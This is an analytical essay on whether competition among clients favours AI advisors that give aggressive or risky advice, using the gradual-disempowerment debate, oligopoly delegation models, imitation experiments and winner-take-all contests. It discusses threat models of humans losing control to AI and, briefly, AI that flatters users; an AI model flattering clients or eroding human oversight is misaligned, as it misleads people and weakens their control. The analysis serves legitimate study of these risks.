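# Whether the market for AI advisors favours aggressive advice

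## The argument, step by step

An AI advisor is an AI system, general-purpose or specialised, that a client asks what to do. The client, which may be a company, a government or a person, still makes the decision and bears the direct consequences. Such systems already advise the leaders of large institutions. In September 2026 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates launched the Cabinet AI Advisor, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. Its 32 specialised advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before ministers and make recommendations drawn from an approved set of sources. In June 2025 the Dubai Media Office had published the government's plan to make a national AI system an advisory member of the cabinet, and of the boards of all federal bodies and government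 companies, from January 2026.

Companies have done the same. Large investors vote on thousands of company resolutions a year, and for a long time they paid "proxy advisors", chiefly ISS and Glass Lewis, to recommend how to vote. JPMorgan's asset-management arm, which manages more than $7 trillion for its clients, cut ties with both firms in January 2026, as Torrenzano (2026) recounts in *Jamie Dimon’s bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*. It turned to an in-house AI platform, Proxy IQ, which analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings and gives recommendations to portfolio managers, according to a press report that the law firm Cooley quotes in *First Institutional Investor to Stop Using Proxy Advisors?*. In a memo that Banking Dive reported, JPMorgan called itself the first major investment firm to stop using outside proxy advisors entirely for its US votes. Its chief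 executive, Jamie Dimon, had called the old advisors incompetent and complained of their undue influence. So clients sack advisors, sometimes for reasons that have little to do with how bold the advice was.

Clients that can choose among competing AI advisors will presumably keep the ones whose recommendations work. The worry is that in contests, where a client's reward depends on doing better than rivals, clients will keep advisors whose advice wins and drop those that urge holding back, even if every advisor in the market faithfully serves whoever is asking. In market selection, as this process is called, the mix of advice in use changes because clients adopt, drop or reconfigure advisors.

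### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related argument. It describes how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over more work, without any AI system seizing power. On this account, institutions serve people tolerably well partly because they need workers, customers and taxpayers. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less, and voting and consumer choice give people less influence. Competition drives this change, because a company that insists on strict human oversight falls behind one that hands decisions to AI, and those who give in to the pressure eventually replace those who resist. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

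### Greenblatt, Krueger and the two teams

In the online discussion under the paper, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt raised probably the most natural objection. Suppose developers manage to build AI systems that are intent-aligned, meaning that each one tries to do what its client wants, whatever the effect on others. People will then ask these systems where a given way of running a company or a state would lead, and if the answer is that everybody ends up powerless, they will do something else. Greenblatt argued that self-interest should be enough for this, without any public spirit, because shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power and will vote accordingly. He allowed that problems which only coordination can solve might turn out differently.

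Some replies questioned whether powerful people would seek advice from an AI, or follow it. Kulveit thought Greenblatt overrated leaders' freedom, since a chief executive or prime minister spends much of their time serving the institution they nominally run. Another participant cited Hugo Chávez, who as president of Venezuela could have consulted any of the world's economists about price controls and either did not ask or did not heed them. It isn't obvious that an AI advisor would have fared better.

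David Krueger, one of the paper's co-authors, objected on different grounds that leaders who heed the warning and hold back will struggle to remain leaders. Speed alone puts them at a disadvantage, he argued, because if AI systems can simulate a human meeting in seconds, it is suicidal for an organisation to wait days for its humans to deliberate. In his simple model, two teams of humans and AI systems, A and B, compete for a week, and whichever has more power at the end survives. Humans run both teams at the start. The humans in A tell their AI to make A as powerful as possible by the end of the week. The humans in B give the same order, but add that they must be sure to stay in charge. Krueger predicts that A survives but its humans lose power, even though both teams' AI systems did what their humans asked.

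Greenblatt thought something like this model was reasonable but disagreed with some of its assumptions. Instead of assuming that only one team survives, he preferred to ask how much power B loses relative to A, and whether B loses it once or keeps losing it. In his version, two AI companies are evenly matched except for luck, which puts B anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead, with each lead equally likely. He also changed the teams' goals. A cares only that power is held by AI systems descended from its own. B wants to maximize the expected resources its humans control.

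If developers have solved alignment, B's AI can pursue power the same way A's does. It lets its humans decide later how to use what it gains, and meanwhile spends a tiny fraction of its resources on keeping them alive. This doesn't slow B down much, so B wins nearly half the time even in a winner-takes-all race. Greenblatt doesn't object to handing day-to-day decisions to AI, but he cares who ultimately decides how to use the gains.

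If alignment remains unsolved, B has to pay for it. Greenblatt supposes that B stops for a month to work on safety, and that the month buys an even chance of success. B now needs a lead of more than one month, which covers two of the six months in the range. Its chance of winning with its humans still in control is therefore

$$\frac{2}{6} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6},$$

a third of the one-half it began with. That is a heavy price. But B pays it once, and Greenblatt sees the failure as an ordinary one (B did not align its AI in time, and A never cared to) and not as a slow draining away of human influence.

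Greenblatt and Krueger differ mainly over the alignment tax, the time or performance that a team gives up to keep its AI aligned. Greenblatt thinks a team makes progress by accepting this loss once, while Krueger expects the loss to recur. Krueger suggested that even a faithful system might tell its client that it can build a successor with only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and that the client will win if the gamble succeeds. Some clients will accept, and if they do so seven times in a row, the chance that the latest system is still aligned falls below one half (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Krueger also expects solid assurance that a system is safe to remain expensive even after developers know how to make it safe, which gives a lasting advantage to whoever skips the check.

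A loss matters much more when it is repeated. A team that falls 1 per cent behind its rival once stays at 99 per cent of the rival's strength, but a team that loses another 1 per cent every month has about 30 per cent after ten years.

Nobody in the exchange had data. Greenblatt picked the three-month range, the month's delay and the even odds to make the reasoning concrete. Within those limits his answer looks right for the question he poses, though loosening B's condition helps his case. Krueger's team B wants to be *sure* that its humans stay in charge, and Greenblatt's wants them to have as much as possible *in expectation*. The delay comes from requiring certainty. Keeping a final say over how to spend the winnings barely slows a team during the race, while requiring a human signature on every decision slows it a little each day. Whether restraint is a handicap therefore depends a good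 deal on which restraint the advisor recommends.

### Three meanings of "aggressive"

Team A is aggressive in an unusual way, because it gambles with its own people's control of the future. Most strategic advice is about more ordinary matters, where "aggressive" covers three things that need separate names.

An advisor can recommend taking more risk, such as putting a drug company's whole research budget behind one promising compound instead of spreading it over five. It can recommend pressing rivals harder, as when an airline's advisor proposes fares below cost on a competitor's only profitable route. It can also recommend shifting more cost onto third parties or the future. A mining company's advisor, for example, might favour a cheap waste pond that will start to leak after thirty years, once the mine has closed. Restraint is advice to hold back in any of these ways, and it includes advice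 to keep a decision in human hands.

Aggressive advice can be harmless to outsiders, or even welcome. An airline's fare war benefits passengers. A drug company's risky bet falls mostly on its own investors, who may have chosen that risk. A waste pond, by contrast, can look prudent on a company's books and still hurt strangers. Proof of a market for risky advice would therefore be weak evidence about whether advisors who recommend harming outsiders also prosper.

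The distinction also limits Greenblatt's reply. He had in mind restraint about control, where a team may have to make a sacrifice only once. A mining company that disposes of its waste properly pays for it every year, and an airline that declines to squeeze a weak competitor gives up profit every year. Ordinary commercial restraint usually carries the recurring cost that Krueger fears, at least until a regulator imposes the same cost on rivals.

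### Faithful to the client, costly to everyone else

Suppose, for illustration, that the waste pond saves the company $10 million, and that its leak will cost people downstream $30 million, of which the company can expect to pay $1 million. The company asks what would serve it best. An intent-aligned advisor recommends the pond because it leaves the company $9 million ahead. The $20 million net loss to everyone combined is irrelevant to the question the company asked. The advisor has neither lied nor malfunctioned. If the company's directors care about the people downstream, they can say so and a faithful advisor will weigh that concern, but intent alignment doesn't add any concern for others that the client lacks.

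Sometimes the clients themselves end up worse off. David Duvenaud, another co-author of the disempowerment paper, gave clickbait video as an example in a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it, and producers know what they are making, but those who switch to longer educational work lose their audience. Giving every producer a faithful AI advisor doesn't change that incentive. Suppose two producers earn 6 each when both make careful videos and 4 each when both make clickbait. If only one makes clickbait, that producer earns 8 and the other earns 3. Each producer then earns more from clickbait whatever the other does, getting 8 instead of 6 if the other makes careful videos and 4 instead of 3 if the other makes clickbait. Two faithful advisors that each consider only what their own client should do will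 therefore both recommend clickbait, and each client will earn 4 instead of the 6 they would have earned if both had made careful videos.

A cleverer advisor would propose a pact. Duvenaud himself called good advice of this sort the biggest reason for hope, since aligned systems could help people see trouble coming and coordinate to avoid it. But he worries that coordination can fail even when everyone can see it failing, as it did before the First World War. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical 2025 reply to the paper, is more hopeful about the very top, because only a few states and AI companies matter there and they deal with one another repeatedly, which can sustain cooperation that a single encounter cannot. That seems a fair point about two superpowers, but it applies less well to a market with thousands of mining companies or video producers.

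The people downstream might also consult their own AI advisors. That would help, but probably not enough, as Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*. Companies and states will have advisors too, and can spend far more on computing power for them. Someone who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, and a clever opponent can sometimes outwit them. Kulveit doubts that a cheap personal model could match the strongest one money can buy. He admits there is no good theory of how differences in cognitive power change the bargains people can reach, and his own group cut nearly all its experiments on the question for lack of funds.

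It can even be unclear who the client is. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit objected that a government's AI systems will serve the institution rather than the person at its head. His example is the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the King's name. Medieval monarchs had a real say over the money its forerunners collected, but the monarch now has none. Another commenter replied that the kings did not drift into this, and that one of them was beheaded first. On Kulveit's view, an advisor faithful to a ministry could give advice that strengthens the ministry while leaving the minister with less and less to decide.

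### Four links

So faithful advisors can do harm. The further claim that the market will favour the harmful ones holds only if four things are true.

1. Aggressive advice wins: clients who follow it do better in their contests than clients who follow restrained advice.
2. Clients notice the difference and credit the advisor with it.
3. Clients switch to the advisor that won, or reconfigure the one they have so that it advises more aggressively.
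4. Developers respond to that demand by building and training advisors that give more of such advice.

Each step is open to doubt. A hard-line advisor works well when rivals back down but can be ruinous when they retaliate. A company that makes one big acquisition in a decade has a single result to judge its advisor by, and that result may be mostly luck. Clients can also be slow to leave, or can choose a product for its price or because their staff already know it. A developer with a hundred million customers, most of whom want help with emails, has little reason to retrain a model to suit a few strategists.

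The effects multiply, so weakness at any step reduces the overall effect. If clients perceive half of the real advantage that aggressive advice brings and act on half of what they perceive, and developers build in half of what they learn from clients' behaviour, then an eighth of the original advantage shapes the next generation of advisors. If clients cannot tell skill from luck at all, none of it does, however well the aggressive advice performed. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about the size of such effects. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people should ask how strong the selection for "compete viciously" really is before concluding that competition will overwhelm people's interest in keeping control.

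Aggressive advice does not need every step in this chain, however, because clients may prefer it for reasons unrelated to results. To make the best case for the other side, the same sceptical reply describes a scenario in which companies sell AI that flatters its users, and states choose AI that justifies the competitive things they already mean to do. Such advice can spread even if it never helps a client win a contest. The author found this case more convincing than expected but still did not consider it a large threat, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that habit may carry over to what they cannot check.

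In Krueger's example of two teams, selection works differently. Team B never notices that Team A's advice was better and never changes its instructions. It loses, and its way of using AI disappears with it. When careful clients fail and careless ones remain, the mix of advice in use becomes more aggressive even though nobody has switched advisors, and developers are left with customers who want aggressive advice. This kind of selection doesn't require buyers to recognise better advice, but it does require contests severe enough to put the loser out of business. It also can't happen faster than careful clients fail, and companies fail fairly often while states hardly ever do.

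## When a hard-line advisor helps the client who hires it

The theory behind the claim that aggressive advice wins is decades older than AI advisors. "Aggressive" here means only pressing a rival harder. In the 1980s economists asked why an owner who cares only about profit might hire a manager who also cares about sales. John Vickers gave an answer in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, worked it out for markets with a few large firms. A rival that expects the manager to produce more cuts its own output, which raises the owner's profit. Economists call this strategic delegation. It works just as well with software in the manager's place, provided the owner does what the software recommends.

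### Two firms and a bonus of 30

Suppose two firms, A and B, make the same product, and each decides how much to produce. The price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. A therefore earns

$$(120 - q_A - q_B)\,q_A,$$

which is largest when A produces half of whatever B leaves of the 120, or $q_A = (120 - q_B)/2$. B reasons the same way. Both are doing the best they can against each other when each produces 40, which makes the price 40 and gives each firm 1,600.

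Now suppose A follows an AI advisor that values each unit sold at 30 more than its price. The advisor recommends $q_A = (150 - q_B)/2$. B knows this and still chooses the output that maximises its own profit, so A produces 60 and B produces 30. The price falls to 30. A earns 1,800, excluding the bonus of 30 per unit, which exists only in the advisor's objective, and B earns 900.

All of A's gain comes from B's retreat. Had B gone on producing 40, A's 60 units would have sold at 20 each and brought in 1,200, well below where A started. There is also such a thing as too hard a line. With a bonus of $s$ per unit, A's profit is

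$$1600 + \tfrac{40}{3}s - \tfrac{2}{9}s^2.$$

This peaks at a bonus of 30, is back to 1,600 at 60, and keeps falling after that.

B can of course get a hard-line advisor too. A's best bonus is then 30 minus a quarter of B's, and the same holds for B, so they settle at 24 each. Each firm produces 48, the price drops to 24, and each earns 1,152. The profits for the four combinations, with A's first, are:

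| | B's advisor is neutral | B's advisor adds 24 per unit |
|---|---|---|
| A's advisor is neutral | 1,600 / 1,600 | 1,024 / 1,792 |
| A's advisor adds 24 per unit | 1,792 / 1,024 | 1,152 / 1,152 |

As with the two clickbait producers, each firm's best choice leaves both worse off. Fanti, Gori and Sodini report in *Managerial delegation theory revisited* that the same thing happens when owners reward managers for market share or for profit relative to a rival's. An advisor that maximises A's profit lead over B is an extreme case. It recommends 60 units whatever B does. This earns A the same 1,800 as before against a neutral rival, but if B has an identical advisor, the two firms put 120 units on the market and the price is zero.

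Customers gain because they buy 96 units at a price of 24 instead of 80 at 40. Fershtman and Judd also found that the distortion shrinks when firms are unsure of their costs in advance and grows when the two firms' costs move together.

### Firms that set prices

The result depends on B backing off. Economists call moves strategic substitutes when pressing harder makes a rival back off, and strategic complements when it makes the rival press harder too. Output decisions are usually substitutes, while pricing decisions are usually complements because a firm tends to cut its prices when a competitor does.

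To see the reversal, suppose A and B sell similar but distinct products and each sets a price. A sells $40 - p_A + p_B$ units, B's demand mirrors this, and production again costs nothing. With neutral advisors, both charge 40, sell 40 units and earn 1,600. If A follows the hard-liner with the bonus of 30, A cuts its price to 20 and B cuts its own to 30 in response. A then sells 50 units but earns only 1,000.

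A soft advisor does better. Suppose A's advisor treats each sale as costing 30 when it costs nothing. A raises its price to 60, B responds by raising its own to 50, and A earns 1,800 on 30 units. If both firms choose soft advisors, they settle at an imaginary cost of 40 per sale, charge 80 and earn 3,200 each. That doubling of profit is exaggerated because customers in this example switch between the two firms but never stop buying, but the direction of the effect is standard. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found that delegation moves firms that compete on quantity towards perfect competition and firms that compete on price towards collusion.

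So the same advisor, with the same bonus, raises its client's profit by 200 in one market and lowers it by 600 in the other. An airline that undercuts a competitor on its only profitable route is probably in the second kind of market, unless the competitor gives up the route. A client can't tell whether a hard-line advisor is worth having without knowing which kind of market it is in.

### What the rival has to see and believe

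B retreated because it knew about A's advisor and expected A to obey. Both assumptions are doing a lot of work.

The harder condition to meet is that A obeys its advisor. Once B has cut its output to 30, A's most profitable output is 45, which would earn it 2,025 instead of 1,800. A is therefore tempted to overrule its advisor as soon as the threat has worked. If B expects this, it won't cut its output, and both firms will produce 40 again. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, a game-theory paper, describes an agent as a commitment device when its instructions are irreversible. An AI advisor normally isn't one, because the client still makes the decision.

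A client could fix that by visibly giving up its veto. This gives companies a reason to take people out of the decision, separate from Krueger's point about slow human meetings. If a board can step in at the last minute, rivals can expect it to. In contests of this kind, following advice to keep the final say in human hands puts the client at a disadvantage even if the humans are as quick as the machine.

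Rivals may learn from a press release which AI system a company uses, but they are unlikely to learn what the company told it to value. In *Game-Playing Agents*, Katz (1991) concluded that a contract outsiders cannot observe can't serve as a commitment if everyone knows that some contract would align the agent fully with its employer and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. He found exceptions when those conditions fail.

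Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, made a better case for hidden instructions. In their example, one player proposes how to split $6, offering the second player either $1 or $5 and keeping the rest. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A second player bargaining in person will accept $1, and the proposer knows it. But the second player can instead hire an agent under a contract that pays the agent for rejecting the low offer. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract. A proposer who reasons that nobody would pay for an agent who was going to accept $1 will offer $5.

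In another equilibrium, the second player never hires an agent, because the proposer would assume the agent was a pushover. Koçkesen and Ok think that assumption is unreasonable, since people don't hire agents by accident. Their argument holds only if hiring costs little relative to what is at stake, only one side can hire an agent, and nobody renegotiates the contract once play begins.

This argument applies poorly to AI advisors. A company may subscribe to one to summarise contracts and save staff time, so a rival can learn almost nothing from the subscription about how the company will behave in a conflict. The client can also rewrite the instructions in a minute without anyone noticing. Strategic delegation therefore seems to have little effect on ordinary AI advice. It would matter more if a company published its advisor's instructions or built a long record of following them.

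### Copying whoever is ahead

Aggression can also spread without threats. Suppose clients copy the most successful firm they can see instead of working out their own best move. In the quantity-setting market, every firm sells at the same price. As long as that price is above cost, the firm with the largest output makes the most money, so clients that copy it produce more.

When both advisors add a bonus of 24 per unit, each firm earns 1,152. If A raises its advisor's bonus to 30, its profit falls to 1,144, but B's falls further, to 1,012. Anyone comparing the two firms would say that A has the better advisor. If B then copies A, both firms earn 1,000, less than either earned before. The firms can keep raising the bonus in this way until it reaches 60 and the price falls to zero.

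In *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, Vega-Redondo (1997) proved a general version. In his model, firms copy whichever output earned the most in the last period, and occasionally one makes a random mistake. As mistakes become rare, the market spends almost all its time where the price equals the cost of producing one more unit, which leaves no profit. At that point, any single firm that changes its output does worse than the firms that don't. The economist Mark Schaffer had proposed this test of stability in 1988, and he argued the following year that firms that maximise profit are not necessarily the best survivors. A firm can give up some profit and still gain an advantage over its rivals if they lose more.

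Schipper (2001), in *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, extended the result to several other games, including contests in which rivals spend money to win a prize and the use of shared resources such as fisheries. The fishery is the more worrying case for the wider argument because fleets that copy the one with the biggest catch run down the stock for whoever fishes next, whereas extra output in an ordinary market lowers prices for customers.

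Copying also undermines the case for soft advisors. When A raised its price to 60, its profit rose by 200, but B earned 2,500, so a ranking by profit would put A's advisor last. Or suppose both firms charge 40 and A cuts its price to 39. A's profit falls from 1,600 to 1,599 and B's falls to 1,560, so A is ahead and B copies it. Repeated undercutting continues until both charge 20 and earn 800, half of what they started with. The reassuring result about price-setting firms therefore holds for clients who judge advice by whether their own profit rises, but if they judge it by which firm earns more, pressing harder looks like the winning advice in both of these markets.

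### Laboratory markets

Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues (2010) showed in *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* that the proof fails if firms' costs differ even slightly, because the market then spends some time at every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount. When they tested this with human players, the competitive outcome still predicted behaviour well.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Learning in Cournot Oligopoly*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (1997) split 120 people in Berlin into groups of four, and each group ran a market for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, each unit cost 1 to make, and players earned money in proportion to their profits. In each round after the first, a player had a two-in-three chance of being allowed to change output. In theory, a group's total output is 49.5 if the four collude, 79.2 if each responds as well as possible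 to the others, and 99 if they copy the leader.

Groups differed only in what their members could see.

| What players knew | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|
| How the market works, and rivals' combined output | 82.6 |
| How the market works, and each rival's output and profit | 91.6 |
| A rough outline of the market, and each rival's output and profit | 96.4 |
| Their own profit only | 93.6 |
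| Nothing about the market, but each rival's output and profit | 138.9 |

The most important comparison is between the top two rows, where players understood the market equally well and had the same on-screen calculator to find their most profitable output. Letting them see how much each rival was making raised output by 9 units, which at those averages roughly halved the group's combined profit. Only 6 of the 24 players who could see everything showed clear signs of copying the top earner, so a minority of imitators may be enough to raise a market's output.

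The third row leaves out one group in which a player repeatedly flooded the market. Players who saw only their own profit also produced well above 79.2, although they had nobody to copy, so imitation can't fully explain high output. In the last row, they produced more than even the copying benchmark and lost money in nearly every round. Huck and colleagues suspected that those players had not understood the situation. Nobody managed to collude. Occasionally a player cut output to about 12 to invite the others to cooperate, but they took advantage until the player gave up.

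In a later paper, *Does information about competitors' actions increase or decrease competition in experimental oligopoly* (2000), Huck, Normann and Oechssler compared markets in which firms saw each rival's actions and profits with markets in which they saw only averages. They again found that more information led to more competition.

All of this comes from fairly short games, and their length matters a great deal. In *From Imitation to Collusion*, Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012) had 72 students play 1,200 rounds of four seconds each, in markets of two or three firms. The students changed opponents every 400 rounds. They saw everyone's output and profit but did not know how the market worked. In the two-firm markets, collusion meant producing 0.1 units each, the mutual best response was 3, and copying the leader led to 6. Over the first 50 rounds the median output was 4.54, much as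 the earlier experiments would predict. It then fell past 3 without levelling off. In the last 400 rounds the median output was 0.28, and the median profit was 68.5 out of a possible 69.

The students had stopped copying the top earner and begun to match their rivals' average output. They also tended to repeat a change if it had raised their profit and to reverse it if it hadn't. Matching quickly punishes a firm that expands, because its rivals expand a few seconds later. Output also fell in three-firm markets, but by less. Median output there went from 3.46 in the first 50 rounds to 2.08 in the last 400, compared with 2.67, the level at which each firm is responding best to the others.

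People do learn to stop copying the winner if they play enough rounds against the same few opponents. Earlier experiments stopped after 40 to 60 rounds, about when this change happens. A company that decides on new factories once a year would need half a century to get that far, and its rivals would have to stay the same throughout. Clients making big strategic decisions may therefore never get past the imitation phase, while those who set prices frequently could do so much sooner.

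### One advisor for both sides

So far each firm has had its own advisor. In practice rivals may well consult the same one, since only a few companies build the leading models.

Sharing a vendor doesn't necessarily change the outcome. If A and B use separate copies of the same model, and each copy serves only its own client's interests and has no information about the other's plans, the copies will give the same advice as two competing products would. The firms still end up at 1,152 each.

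The outcome changes if the vendor earns more when both clients do well. Bernheim and Whinston (1985), in *Common Marketing Agency as a Device for Facilitating Collusion*, studied rival firms that independently hand part of their marketing to an agent of their choice. They found an equilibrium in which the firms hire the same agent, each sets the price a cartel would set, and each pays the agent a simple commission. The firms never have to agree among themselves. In effect, they sell their businesses to a single party, which then has a strong incentive to keep them from competing.

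In the quantity-setting example, a vendor that takes a percentage of both clients' revenue wants to maximise their combined revenue. Helping A to beat B yields a total of 2,700, and giving both clients hard-line advisors yields 2,304, but if each client produces only 30 units the total is 3,600. Each client then makes 1,800, the same as the lone hard-liner made. A vendor that charges a flat subscription has a much weaker incentive to maximise combined revenue, although it may still prefer not to bankrupt one customer to help another. In *Common Agency*, Bernheim and Whinston (1986) examined the general problem of several parties trying to influence one agent, and found that their independent efforts lead to an efficient choice only under certain conditions.

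A shared advisor could therefore weaken rivals' incentive to be aggressive, at their customers' expense. The price in the example rises to 60, compared with 40 under neutral advisors and 24 under hard-liners. American prosecutors have made a similar complaint about software that recommends rents to competing landlords. A shared advisor also has difficulty serving each client faithfully. If B is going to produce 30, A would do best to produce 45, which would earn A 2,025 and cut B's earnings to 1,350. The vendor cannot give that advice to both clients and keep the price at 60, so at least one of them is paying for advice that isn't the best for it.

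## Contests where only rank counts and high-variance advice

Pressing a rival harder works only if the rival reacts in the right way. "Aggressive" can also mean taking more risk, which may win contests even if rivals don't react. Advice is high-variance if its results are more spread out than those of the alternative and no better on average. Such advice has no obvious appeal to a client that keeps whatever it earns, but it can be very attractive to one that gains only by coming first.

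### Twenty clients and one prize

Suppose 20 clients compete for a single prize, which goes to whoever gets the best result. Nineteen of them follow cautious advice, and their results follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about two-thirds fall between −1 and 1. The last client follows a bold advisor. Its average result is also 0, but its standard deviation is 2. The bold client's chance of coming first is

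$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \Phi(x)^{19}\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\varphi\!\left(\tfrac{x}{2}\right)dx \approx 0.19,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a cautious client's result is below $x$. With cautious advice it would have won 5 per cent of the time. The best of the 19 cautious results is typically about 1.8, which a cautious client reaches less than 4 per cent of the time and the bold client 18 per cent of the time.

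The bold client also comes last 19 per cent of the time, but in this contest last place is no worse than second. A client can win even with clearly worse advice. If the bold advisor lowers its client's average by a full standard deviation, the client comes first about 8 per cent of the time and last 34 per cent of the time.

If all 20 clients take this worse advice, each client's chance of winning returns to 5 per cent, and their average result falls from 0 to −1. None has a reason to return to cautious advice, because the only client to switch back would win less than 3 per cent of the time.

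All of this depends on how many rivals there are and who gets a prize.

| Contest | Chance of a prize with cautious advice | Chance with bold advice (same average) |
|---|---|---|
| One rival, one prize | 50% | 50% |
| Two rivals, one prize | 33% | 40% |
| 19 rivals, one prize | 5% | 19% |
| 19 rivals, ten equal prizes | 50% | 50% |
| 19 rivals, a prize for all but the last | 95% | 81% |

High-variance advice gives no advantage in a contest between two equally matched rivals, and it does harm when the main aim is to avoid coming last. Fang and Noe (2018), in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*, showed that easier standards reduce the incentive to gamble, and that selection then reflects ability more closely.

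### Which gambles take over

Dekel and Scotchmer (1999), in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*, tested the old conjecture that winner-take-all contests produce risk-takers. In their model, players inherit a preference for one gamble from a fixed list and meet in random groups. The player with the best result in each group wins, and the group's entire next generation inherits the winner's preference. In the market for advisors, this would be like every client in a group switching to the winner's advisor.

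Risk-taking doesn't reliably spread in small groups. A sure payoff of 1 has the same average as a long shot that pays 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. In pairs, the sure payoff wins two times out of three, so it displaces the long shot. But another gamble with the same average, which pays 1.5 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise, beats the sure payoff two times out of three. Success between two contestants depends on how often a gamble comes out ahead, and adding spread can make that more or less likely.

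In larger groups, those with five or more players, the long shot wins more than its share against the sure thing no matter how many players have already adopted it, so it spreads until everyone uses it. Dekel and Scotchmer proved that in large enough groups, selection favours the gamble with the best odds of exceeding any very high result, almost regardless of how it performs the rest of the time.

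They expected one contest across the whole population to have the same effect, but its effect turned out to be weaker. Suppose one gamble yields 1 or 2 and another yields 0 or 2, with equal chances in each case. The first is better, and it takes over when players meet in many separate groups. In one huge contest, somebody always gets 2, so the difference between 0 and 1 hardly ever matters and neither gamble drives out the other. A gamble reliably takes over such a contest if it can produce results that the alternative can never reach. A single worldwide market therefore favours risky advice in general less than one might think, though it strongly favours advice that occasionally achieves results no other advice can.

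### When laggards gamble and leaders play safe

Contestants often know the score before the end, and the one behind can gain by taking more risk. Suppose a company is one unit behind its only rival with one period left, and the rival stands still. The company has a 2 per cent chance of overtaking if its last move has a standard deviation of 0.5, 16 per cent if it is 1, and 31 per cent if it is 2. The leader gains by avoiding risk, because if it also takes a gamble with a standard deviation of 2, the laggard's chance rises from 31 to 36 per cent.

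Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, found conditions under which the leader in a race with no fixed end chooses the safe technology and the laggard chooses the risky one. Anderson and Cabral (2004), in *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?*, reached a similar result for patient players who are far enough ahead or behind. The same faithful advisor could recommend caution while a client is ahead and a desperate gamble once that client has fallen behind.

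A laggard also has reason to do something different from the leader. If both pursue the same line of research, they tend to succeed or fail together, and the laggard stays behind. In Cabral (2000), *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect*, the laggard picks a less promising path because its outcome is less correlated with the leader's, and this widens the gap on average.

With many rivals, leaders lose much of their reason for caution. Suppose a company is one unit ahead of 19 rivals, each about to take a gamble with a standard deviation of 2. If the leader doesn't gamble, it wins about once in a thousand contests, because at least one rival will almost certainly overtake it. If it takes the same gamble, it wins 12 per cent of the time. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) worked out the general case in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*. With more than two contestants, everyone starts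 with as much risk as possible. In the final period only the leader cuts back, provided its lead is big enough, and the lead it needs grows with the number of rivals.

### Gambling at bad odds

Contestants may also put in less effort. In Hvide's *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (2002), they choose both their effort and the spread of their results, and the only equilibrium has too much risk and little effort. Effort adds little to the chance of winning when the outcome depends mostly on luck. Hvide's remedy is to give the top prize to the most moderate result. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, in *Choosing Your Own Luck* (2023), nonetheless found that giving the entire prize to the winner produces more effort than dividing it, even when contestants can choose their risk. Both results can hold, because even the most effective prize scheme may still produce little effort.

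Seel and Strack (2012), in *Gambling in Contests*, asked how much risk people would take when the gamble loses money on average. Each contestant holds an asset whose value moves at random and usually drifts downwards. Contestants see only their own asset, can stop at any time, and must stop if its value reaches zero. The contestant with the highest final value wins.

Contestants would keep the most money if they all stopped at once, but that outcome isn't stable. If everyone else stops at 100, a contestant who holds on until the value reaches either 101 or zero will win 100 times out of 101 at fair odds. Others then have to aim for 102, and so on. In equilibrium, people gamble even though they expect to lose money. A contestant who starts with less than a rival gambles more. They first play until the asset is either worthless or level with the rival's starting value, and if it reaches that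 value, they then play as the rival does.

The expected loss is largest when the odds are moderately bad. Contestants soon give up on terrible odds, and they lose little on average at near-fair odds, however long they play.

Embrey, Seel and Reiss (2024), in *Gambling in risk-taking contests*, tested this on 240 students in Maastricht. Values started at 15 and moved up or down by 1 every quarter of a second. The students also played alone, and then their chance of winning the prize was proportional to the final value, so stopping at once was always best.

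| Chance of an upward step | Students who gambled in the contest | Students who gambled alone | Average final value in the contest | Predicted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.6% | 95.5% | 94.8% | 14.69 | 14.54 |
| 47% | 82.0% | 79.2% | 12.86 | 13.71 |
| 33.75% | 26.2% | 36.2% | 14.70 | 14.53 |

The contest results fit the theory quite well, including the bigger loss in the middle row. But the students gambled about as much when they had nobody to beat, and at the worst odds they gambled more. A taste for gambling seems to explain much of their behaviour. Competition had a clearer effect in other experiments that Embrey and colleagues summarise. Nieken and Sliwka found that players with a handicap tended to take more risk, and Eriksen and Kvaløy found that risk-taking rose as a tournament became more competitive, even though the best strategy was to take no risk.

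### Fund managers

Mutual funds offer decades of data on advisors whom clients compare by rank. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry*, an article in strategy+business by the finance researchers Keith Brown and Laura Starks, reports that investors put new money mostly into the year's top performers and tend to leave existing money where it is. A fund company earns a percentage of the money it manages, so a very good year brings in much more than a very bad year loses. Managers' pay can work similarly. In the article's example, a manager gets a bonus of 100 per cent of salary for finishing in the top quarter, 50 per cent for the next quarter, and nothing for finishing in the bottom half.

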